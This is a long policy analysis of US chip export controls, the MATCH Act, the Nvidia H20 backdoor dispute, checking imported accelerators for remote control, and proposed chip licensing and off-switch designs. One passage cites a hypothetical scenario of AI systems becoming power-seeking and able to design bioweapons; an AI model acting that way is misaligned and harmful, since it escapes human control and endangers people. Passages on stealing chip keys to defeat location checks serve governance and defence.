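In 2025 the United States agreed to let companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced chips, on condition that they met American security and reporting requirements. These conditions bind the buyer much more tightly than the seller. A company that breaks them can lose its chips, while shipments still depend on licences that Washington can withdraw.

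| Assurance | What the importing state gets | How far it binds the United States |
|---|---|---|
| G7 "trusted partner" talks | Discussion of access to advanced models | Not at all |
| Informal guarantee to the EU over Pax Silica | Freedom not to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Politically, while the officials who gave it are in office and keep to it |
| Gulf chip agreements | An expectation of chips if buyers meet security conditions | Weakly, because shipments still need licences |
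| Export licence | Permission for stated shipments | Legally valid, but BIS can revoke it without notice |
| November 2026 exemption for American-owned companies | Easier supply to American data centres on its soil | Legally, until BIS changes the rule |
| Purchase contract | A seller's promise to deliver | Not at all; it binds only the seller |

### ASML and counter-leverage

A state that can't get a guarantee may try to ensure that a cut-off would also hurt the supplier. The Netherlands looks well placed to use this counter-leverage, because TSMC can't make Nvidia's best accelerators without ASML's machines. In principle, the Dutch government could answer an American cut-off by refusing export licences for new machines or stopping ASML from servicing those already in use.

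A Dutch threat to cut off ASML's machines or servicing would be hard to carry out well. The United States can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but a ban on new ASML machines would take many months to reduce the supply of chips. Ending the servicing of installed machines would work faster. Either measure would first hurt TSMC in Taiwan, then every country that buys accelerators, including the Netherlands. ASML also relies on American technology, such as light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the company. Portugal or Greece couldn't use the threat unless the Dutch government chose to act for them.

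For now, the pressure in Congress is for tighter export controls. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban sales to China of deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type that ASML still sells there, and restrict exports to five Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would extend the foreign direct product rule to equipment containing any American technology, wherever it was made, according to The Next Web.

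The bill's servicing rules are especially relevant to an importing state. Office of Rep. Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists limits on servicing and technical support for all factories run by the five companies, including support for machines they bought legally and paid for years ago. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban would cover repairs, software updates and training. Factories would lose the help they need to keep their machines accurate and running, even though nobody would switch the machines off. A government could restrict support for accelerators in the same way.

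Faisal reports that China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's expected revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch government called the reach of the MATCH Act unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten then said he would raise the issue with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

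The bill has moved slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, and its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these tools. Neither chamber had voted on it by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* (2026). In December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill might be delayed until 2027. Dutch objections may have contributed to the delay, but there is no direct evidence that they did, and Congress delays many bills.

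If the bill passes, it will undercut the informal guarantee that France obtained over Pax Silica. American officials told the EU that it need not copy their controls, but their word doesn't bind Congress. The law would also be hard to reverse. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the executive branch has traditionally set export controls and can change them quickly, whereas the bill would make American policy on chipmaking equipment "almost immutable".

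A credible alternative supplier probably gives an importing state more influence than the threat of retaliation. In 2025 the Trump administration relaxed its controls on some Nvidia chips for China, reasoning that a ban would give Huawei the market. Importing states without a domestic supplier like Huawei can still buy some of their systems from a second supplier or run open-weight models, and let Washington see that they are doing so.

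### The case for an American guarantee

Reiners argues that the United States should promise Europe access to its AI. Washington wants allies to build on American chips and models, but fear of being cut off pushes them to look elsewhere. The EU and Canada already plan to look for alternatives together. Chinese open-weight models are another option, because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. The United States also needs European help to reduce its reliance on Chinese critical minerals.

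American officials have answered mainly by criticising European ambitions. In a blog post, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the pursuit of technological sovereignty backward and counterproductive. Reiners objects that Helberg ignored why Europeans pursue it, and adds that Washington wants loyalty from its allies while "reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient".

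Two arguments for keeping discretion are stronger than Helberg's. The first is that a country with guaranteed access to chips would attract anyone who wanted to pass them on to China. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, and such losses have also prompted proposals, such as the Chip Security Act, to build controls into the chips themselves. The second is that a developer or a government may discover a model's dangerous ability only after release. If Washington had promised uninterrupted access before June 2026, it would have had to break the promise or leave Fable 5 available while officials assessed the reported flaw.

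These arguments justify an exception for emergencies and proven diversion, but not withholding spare parts from a finance ministry that has followed the rules. The supplier state would decide what counts as an emergency, so a broad exception would leave the guarantee almost worthless. Reiners is right that uncertainty drives allies away, but a general promise of access would not remove much of that uncertainty.

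A narrower promise would be easier for the United States to keep and for an importing state to check. The United States could promise allies that any new restriction will apply only to future sales, and that spares, repairs and signed updates for installed equipment will continue for at least two years. It could limit exceptions to named organisations and publish the reasons for each. It would still be free to block sales of new chips and to stop a dangerous model.

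A guarantee of supply would still need a legal form. An official's promise may last only until the official leaves, and BIS can rewrite a regulation in days, as it did in November. A statute or a treaty would be harder to undo, though no document can force a government to issue a licence during a crisis. The ministry should therefore value even a written guarantee by how much time it would provide to find another supplier. Two years of assured spares and updates would provide two years, and the ministry would need to start looking on the day the restriction was announced.

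## Checking imported chips for remote control

The finance ministry needs no further export licence to run its own work on accelerators already in its basement, but it still has to check whether anyone abroad can access them remotely. The maker openly keeps some control over every chip it sells, and officials can identify most of that control from manuals and contracts. A hidden function is much harder to rule out. In 2025, China accused Nvidia of having one in its chips and Nvidia denied it, but neither gave evidence that an outsider could check.

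### What the maker still controls

If Nvidia refused to supply new firmware, drivers or repairs, working accelerators would keep running, but without patches. On recent models, the driver loads part of the firmware each time the accelerator starts, so a ministry that loses its driver files can lose that firmware too.

Licence servers are different because failing to get a licence can interrupt work. Nvidia sells software that divides one accelerator among several virtual machines, each of which borrows a licence from a server. Without a valid licence, the software restricts what the virtual machine can do. The ministry can run the licence server in its own building, but the licences on it still expire. This doesn't damage the chip, and engineers can usually get it working again by assigning each whole accelerator to one machine, though this is less efficient.

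Most data-centre servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff switch the server on and off or reinstall its software remotely. Its firmware usually comes from the server's manufacturer, so the ministry has a second company to consider. The controller would keep working if that company withdrew support, but an intruder who gained access to it could switch off the server and every accelerator inside. This documented feature is the closest thing to a kill switch in an ordinary data centre, and many organisations protect it badly.

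### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for China after the United States tightened its export controls in 2023. The US government banned sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

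Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice, which gave two main grounds for summoning Nvidia. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature". The lawmakers' proposal concerns future chips, and the experts' claim, even if true, doesn't show that Nvidia had put either technology into the H20. The notice didn't identify any circuit, piece of code or suspicious transmission.

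Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, said a hardware backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chips could allow "remote shutdown", according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China, says state media*. The People's Daily, another state outlet, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia.

Nvidia replied on the evening of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It then made a longer argument in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed at Washington as much as Beijing, since some American policymakers wanted to require such controls. Its main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave users strong encryption, but the government could obtain a copy of the key. Researchers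 found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that the government's access alone was enough to destroy users' confidence.

The Clipper chip example supports Nvidia's view that built-in access is bad policy, but it is much weaker evidence that Nvidia's chips have none. The American government announced the Clipper chip's access system openly, so buyers could refuse it, whereas Crypto AG's customers bought rigged machines for decades without knowing it. Nvidia's commercial interest is better evidence for its denial, because proof of a backdoor would damage its sales everywhere. That interest would not protect a customer if the US government secretly compelled the company to help, or if an intruder had stolen Nvidia's signing key.

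The summons could have led to a penalty under Chinese law, but was not one itself. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review that took about seven weeks, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from the company. With Nvidia, officials used less formal means. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August they had sent notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and security work. Within weeks, the regulator banned the purchase of Nvidia chips.

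That autumn the authorities told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that data centres less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel planned purchases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

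The same thing happened with the H200, a much faster chip that Washington later approved for China. According to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*, Chinese customs officers were told in January 2026 not to let it in. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing's hesitation had stalled every sale. Some trade must have resumed after that, because Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them in November.

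This record fits industrial policy better than the discovery of a particular flaw. The data-centre order covered every foreign maker, including AMD and Intel. A government that had found a backdoor would also have had good reason to publish the proof and damage Nvidia's reputation worldwide, though it might have kept quiet to avoid revealing how it searched. Chinese officials may have sincerely feared a backdoor without finding one, since American politicians were publicly calling for controls in chips. An importing state can't treat the H20 case as evidence of a backdoor, but it can learn from China's response, which was strictest for government work.

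### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia offers an optional service for monitoring accelerators remotely, announced in December 2025 and now called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud, where the owner views the results on a dashboard.

The agent reports how busy each accelerator is, along with its power use, temperature, speed, memory use and errors. It also collects details of the server's processor, disks, network connections and software versions. Nvidia says in its technical introduction that the agent collects only data about the machines and their condition, which would exclude the ministry's documents. The data would still show a foreign company how many accelerators the ministry has and when they are busiest. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default storage period of 365 days,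 which the customer can change.

The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" by location, but the owner assigns the zones, so a label is weak evidence of where a chip is. The software can also estimate a location from the delay in messages between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, which cites Reuters.

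On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Fleet Intelligence also performs remote attestation, in which the chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it is running. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the measurements with the company's records and return a pass or a fail. This can catch firmware changes made by an intruder but not those made by Nvidia itself, because the altered version would match Nvidia's records.

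The published agent can't issue commands to the accelerators. Nvidia describes it as read-only, and its source code is public, so the ministry's engineers can check this. Its manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, lists commands that the owner types on the owner's own machine. One of them, "unenroll", deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data. Another saves the same data to local files without a network connection. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* concludes that Nvidia could not use the tool to switch off smuggled chips even if it found them. A later version could behave differently, so the ministry would have to check each new version before installing it.

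On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies, mostly smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, that specialise in renting out accelerators. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the American export-control agency. It says the service covers over 100,000 accelerators and that it will continue to inspect customers' sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Bloomberg had reported a narrower requirement weeks earlier, that Southeast Asian providers register to become official Nvidia partners.

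Software that Nvidia introduced as optional thus became compulsory for some foreign customers within a year. Nvidia's 2025 blog post had distinguished kill switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user", a description that no longer quite fits the software these customers must run. A provider that unenrolled could keep its chips running, but Nvidia would notice that the data had stopped and could probably refuse the next order, which is a serious threat to a company that has to keep expanding. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that one Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia said his firm would readily adopt the software if it helped them get approval for chips.

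The requirement does not cover a ministry that owns its servers and uses them only for its own work, but it does affect one that rents from a local neocloud. A ministry that rents should ask the neocloud what data it sends abroad.

### Looking for a hidden function

Engineers have four main ways to check a chip for hidden functions without relying on the maker's word. The costs below are rough estimates.

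| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring | Unexpected connections and regular reports to the maker | A function that stays silent until it receives a signal; the contents of encrypted messages | Part-time work for one or two engineers, with ordinary equipment |
| Firmware analysis | Undocumented commands, expiry dates, changes between versions | Functions built into the circuits; code that the maker has encrypted | A specialist team for months, and more work for every new version |
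| Comparison with a trusted sample | A board or firmware file that somebody altered on its way to the buyer | Anything the maker put into every chip | Low for photographs, X-rays and firmware files, if a trusted sample exists |
| Physical imaging | Added or changed circuits | Changes that don't show in the images; circuits whose purpose nobody can work out | A specialist laboratory for months or longer, and the loss of each chip examined |

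Network monitoring is more useful for accelerators than for many other devices because an accelerator normally has no radio. Anything it sends has to go through the server and along a cable that the ministry can monitor. Engineers should monitor the cable from a separate device, because a compromised server could hide its own traffic.

In physical imaging, a laboratory opens the chip's package, strips the chip layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software then reconstructs the circuits from the pictures. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and a few thousand might be enough for a circuit that waits for a particular number and then stops the chip. If the laboratory has the maker's design files, it can compare them with the reconstructed circuits; otherwise it has to work out what each part is for. The comparison can reveal only what somebody added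 at the factory, because a function in the original design would appear in both.

Testing the chip's behaviour isn't a reliable way to find a hidden circuit either. If the circuit reacts only to one particular 64-bit number, an engineer who doesn't know the number has 2⁶⁴ possibilities to try, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tries a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

Sampling brings another difficulty. If the maker put the function into every chip, examining one chip is enough, provided the method can recognise the function. An attacker who tampers with a shipment may alter only a few. Suppose 10 of the ministry's 1,000 accelerators are altered, and inspectors examine 5 chosen at random with a method that never fails. Their chance of picking at least one altered chip is about

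1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

They would have to examine about 260 chips for a 95 per cent chance. If the method destroyed the chips, the ministry would lose a quarter of its computing power.

A clean result is some evidence that the chips contain no remote-control function, but its strength depends on how likely the inspection was to find one. Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that their chips contain such a function. If the inspection would find it half the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 2.6 per cent. If it would find it one time in ten, the estimate falls only to 4.5 per cent, and telling the minister that the chips "passed" would be misleading.

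### Buses and inverters

Investigators have looked for remote control in other imported equipment. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, drove a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL into a disused mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere with the tests. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus's software over the mobile network for updates and fault-finding, which gave it access to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have used the connection to stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

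Ruter established that Yutong had the capability, but found no sign that the company had misused it. The connection was an update channel like those in many modern vehicles. Because the bus used a single mobile connection, an operator could cut it off by removing the SIM card. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so it could examine updates before they reached the buses.

The evidence on inverters is thinner. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form that the grid uses, and many connect to the internet so that their makers can maintain them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Some of the devices in the batteries were cellular radios, which could have let somebody bypass the firewalls that utilities use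 to block outside connections. But the report relied on two anonymous sources, who didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. It also didn't establish what the devices were for, and a manufacturer may fit the same communication board to several products and document it badly.

Reuters also reported that in November 2024 somebody in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. This is closer to remotely disabling equipment that customers owned than any of the older cases, from Iran's F-14s to Huawei's phones. No government is known to have ordered the shutdown.

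In the bus case, the risk came from a connection that engineers could find and control without taking a processor apart. The same is probably true of most imported accelerators, because an attacker could use their management controllers and update tools more easily than a secret circuit.

### What to do first

A ministry with a limited budget should take these steps in order, because the first protects it even against functions it can't find.

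1. **Isolate the network.** The accelerators should have no route to the internet, and users should reach them through a gateway that passes only the requests and answers the work needs. The management controllers need a separate network open to a few named staff. A remote command is then useless unless it can get through the gateway, perhaps hidden in a document. Isolation would not help against a chip that stops on a set date or needs regular permission from outside to keep working, as some proposed designs would. A long disconnection test with the clocks moved forward, as for a sovereign cloud, may reveal this, though a timer inside the chip might ignore the server's clock.

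2. **Control updates.** Staff should download each update on a separate computer, check its signature and compare its digital fingerprint with the one that other customers received. A difference could reveal an update made for one target, which a signature check would miss. They should then run the update on a single server for a few weeks before installing it elsewhere. The delay leaves known flaws open for longer, but an isolated system can better afford to wait.

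3. **Keep tested firmware.** The ministry needs offline copies of the last firmware, drivers and AI software that worked together, along with any licence files. Staff should practise rebuilding a server from them. Some devices refuse to go back to older firmware after an update, so engineers have to find out whether theirs do before they install a new version.

4. **Inspect samples.** The cheap checks come first: photographing and X-raying a few boards from each delivery, and comparing them with boards bought through another dealer. Physical imaging makes sense for very few ministries acting alone. Several importing states that use the same accelerator could share the cost of one examination, and should agree beforehand on what they would do if it found something.

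## Judging proposals for controls built into chips

Inspectors look for controls that a maker may have hidden in a chip, but American researchers and lawmakers have proposed adding controls openly. They call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip or its firmware that report on or limit how the chip is used. An importing state may soon have to decide which of them it can accept in the chips it buys.

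Advocates of these controls mainly want to stop smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from an American defence think tank, says that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip after it leaves the country. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

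Some advocates also want chip controls to help enforce agreements on dangerous AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a scenario in which a laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to design bioweapons. Governments might then agree to stop that work everywhere, and chip controls would help them enforce the agreement, including in data centres they cannot visit.

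For either purpose, the control has to work even when the chip's owner opposes it. The chip cannot distinguish a smuggler from a finance ministry. It can only check for a valid signature, so the authority that issues signatures can withhold them from the ministry as well as from the smuggler.

### Location verification

The leading design uses landmark servers, trusted computers at known places. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip takes 6 ms, the signal had at most 3 ms in each direction:

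3 ms × 200 km per ms = 600 km

The chip is therefore within 600 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per ms, so an official who suspects a smuggler of using a microwave link should allow for 900 km. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take indirect routes and computers need time to respond.

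Owners can delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but they can't make the signal travel faster. A lawful owner with a slow connection may therefore fail the test. This risk is greatest near a restricted country. A data centre 100 km from the border would have to answer a nearby server within 1 ms to prove which side of the border it was on.

A smuggler's best chance of defeating location verification is to steal the chip's key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with the chip and laboratory tools could extract the key, since Nvidia did not design this part of its chips to resist advanced physical attacks. A decoy computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer location checks meant for a chip in China.

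Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their method, many parts of the chip race to update the same counter, and the order in which they finish serves as a fingerprint. They tested 24 Nvidia H200s and identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of only 1 per cent, or 29 ms, could hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that inconsistent timing would defeat the method and call for more tests of its security and stability.

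Simple location checks should be cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect such checks to be possible within about a year, though the checks would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a longer estimate of two to four years.

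Location verification alone can't disable a chip. It does require chips to answer a foreign server, which is an immediate problem for a ministry that has isolated its accelerators from the internet. The ministry's gateway could let through only the server's random numbers and the chips' signed answers, but each millisecond of delay it added would make the chips look 100 km farther away.

The alternative is to let inspectors into the data centre. CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying group that supports location checks, presents on-site audits as protection for air-gapped data centres. In the audit Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner hands over a plan of the racks and a list of serial numbers, and inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list.

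Inspectors can no longer rely on labels alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with a smuggling scheme that allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial numbers to replace machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works. A ministry that agrees to audits should settle in advance which rooms the inspectors may enter, who employs them and what they may connect to its machines.

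### Offline licensing

Offline licensing gives the authority much more power, because a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The authority signs a licence for a specific chip at the owner's request, and the owner delivers it to the chip over a network or on a disk. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires, then slows down or stops. The word "offline" can mislead a buyer, because the chip doesn't need a connection but still needs a new licence from the authority each time the old one expires.

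Suppose the ministry has 1,000 accelerators with 30-day licences, staggered so that about 33 expire each day. If the authority stops renewing them, the ministry loses one thirtieth of its original capacity each day. The share left after t days is

1 − t/30

The ministry has two thirds of its capacity after 10 days, half after 15 and none after 30. If every licence expired on the same date, it would keep all its capacity until then and lose it at once, possibly the next morning.

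A one-year licence would spread the decline over a year. It would also let a chip stolen just after renewal run for a year, so an authority worried about smuggling will prefer short licences. CNAS also sees renewals as a useful way to force owners to install security updates. This is a drawback for the ministry, which could no longer test an update for a few weeks before installing it everywhere.

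Some licences limit how much work a chip does instead of how long it runs. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations. If a licence covers 30 days at full load, a ministry that cuts its work to one fifth could make it last 150 days. It would need a list of essential tasks ready on the day the licensor refuses to renew.

### Embedded off-switches

If a single component checks the licence, an expert who defeats it can unlock the whole chip. Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator, each controlling a simple but necessary function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

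When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero and won't work. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that number only. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, adds to its allowance and starts working. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops at zero. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has shielded and disconnected.

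The blocks would take up little room. Petrie puts each at about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

Petrie argues that the design would be hard to defeat. The random number makes an old licence useless, the chip stores no secret for a thief to extract, and most common tools for editing circuits are too coarse for chips this small. Nobody has yet had a finished chip on which to test these arguments. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A government would be harder to stop because it might know of a flaw in the cryptography or have influenced the chip's manufacture. Engineers would have to check that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

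For an importing state, some of the details matter more than the strength of the lock. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut while licences were being refused would stop every affected chip, however much of its allowance remained. Staggering renewals would not prevent this. The ministry could not stockpile licences either, because each one must be issued for a number that the block has only just generated.

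The built-in key also ties the chip to the same authority for life. If an ally holds the signing key and later becomes hostile, the ministry can't switch the chips to another authority. If somebody destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would stop working permanently. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, storing the keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips.

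Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to shut out lawful users. The proposed defences deal with intruders and accidents, and Petrie explicitly leaves out how the authority decides whom to license. If the authority ordered a cut-off, the system would therefore be working as designed.

Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that uses security hardware already in chips. It would be easier to defeat but quicker to introduce, and an update might add it to accelerators already in use. A ministry that controls its own updates could refuse this one. Once installed, the update could be difficult to reverse, because some chips, apparently including the H100, block a return to older firmware.

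### Rules that can change after the sale

A licence normally allows or stops all of a chip's work, but other designs restrict only certain uses. Training a very large model takes thousands of accelerators that exchange data at high speed, while the ministry's fraud software may need only a few. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting how many accelerators an owner can link together. A limit of 256 would not affect the fraud software but would obstruct a secret attempt to train a frontier model.

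Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further by enforcing rules that governments could agree on later. A secure, tamper-resistant processor beside the accelerator would check the chip's work against the current rules and block anything they forbid. The agreed parties would change the rules by signing a new version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a strong FlexHEG could make location checks unnecessary, since governments could trust the chip to follow the rules wherever it was.

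*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip-producing states could sell chips with limited networking to countries that they would not trust with ordinary ones. This could help importing states that can't buy advanced chips at all. But if the limit can be changed after the sale, a buyer that accepts a limit of 256 linked chips may later have it lowered to eight. A fixed limit would be safer for the buyer, though it would go out of date as developers learned to train dangerous models on fewer chips. Before accepting an adjustable limit, a state should find out whose signatures can change the limit and whether the state has a vote.

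### Who could hold the keys

The same chip can pose a small or a serious risk depending on who holds the signing key. A chip maker has to obey its home government, so an importing state should treat a key held by Nvidia much like one held by the US government. Nvidia might also refuse a licence in a commercial dispute.

No arrangement for joint control between a buyer and a seller can both protect the buyer from a refusal and let the seller refuse a dishonest buyer. If both have to sign each licence, either can stop the chips, so the buyer gains no protection from the seller. If either signature is enough, the seller can't cut the buyer off, but it also can't stop the buyer from licensing smuggled chips.

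An international body could divide the power to license chips among more governments. Suppose nine members each hold part of the key and any five can issue a licence. At least five members would then have to refuse before an owner lost the use of its chips. If a licence needed seven signatures, three members could block it. A lower threshold protects lawful owners better, but it also lets a smaller group of governments license a dangerous project.

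Which states are members matters as much as the threshold. An agreement among chip-producing states would give most importing states no vote, and their suppliers may well act together in a crisis. Members would also need to meet and sign on time, because a deadlock has the same effect as a refusal in all these licensing designs.

| Who signs licences | Who can stop the chips | Effect on the importing state |
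|---|---|---|
| Maker | The maker, or its government by ordering it to refuse | Exposed to commercial disputes as well as foreign policy |
| Supplier state | The supplier state | Exposed to any change in relations |
| Buyer and seller, both required | Either of them | No protection against the seller |
| Buyer or seller, either sufficient | Only both together | Well protected, but the seller has little reason to accept |
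| International body | Enough members to block a licence, or a deadlock | Depends on the threshold and on whether the state and its friends are members |

Critics fear that these controls would concentrate power in Washington, where most of the keys would probably be. CNAS answers that Washington already controls exports bluntly because it can't see where chips go, and that better information would let it restrict fewer buyers. CNAS recommends exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. That could be a good bargain for a state that would otherwise get no chips, but the supplier state could change the rule later, and the control would still be in the chips.

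### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House version, reproduced by congress.wiki, gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

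Later versions gave the government more time and exporters more choice. The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill that June would give the secretary 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. It covers chips and computers for data centres, and lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

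- regular audits or stocktakes at the approved site
- regular statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of the chips or from another body the secretary considers reliable
- location checks through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that gives the secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

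The requirements could differ by region and by company. An American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to sign a statement, while a locally owned competitor might have to accept audits or location checks. The November 2026 export rule already favours American operators in a similar way.

The June text applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a ministry that kept its existing accelerators would not need to change them, though it might if it gave them to a university. The secretary could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and could require exporters to report when a check failed. The text also calls for advice on relaxing export controls for chips that carry these mechanisms, but doesn't require anyone to follow that advice.

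CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is weaker. Under it, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This clause doesn't ban kill switches, and the text leaves the secretary's other export-control powers intact. It also lets the secretary require stronger mechanisms after an assessment due within two years. An importing state that wants a ban should check whether the final law uses the word "prohibit".

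Some critics find the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 called only for "periodic" inspections. It did not require surprise visits, so smugglers who knew when an inspector was coming could prepare.

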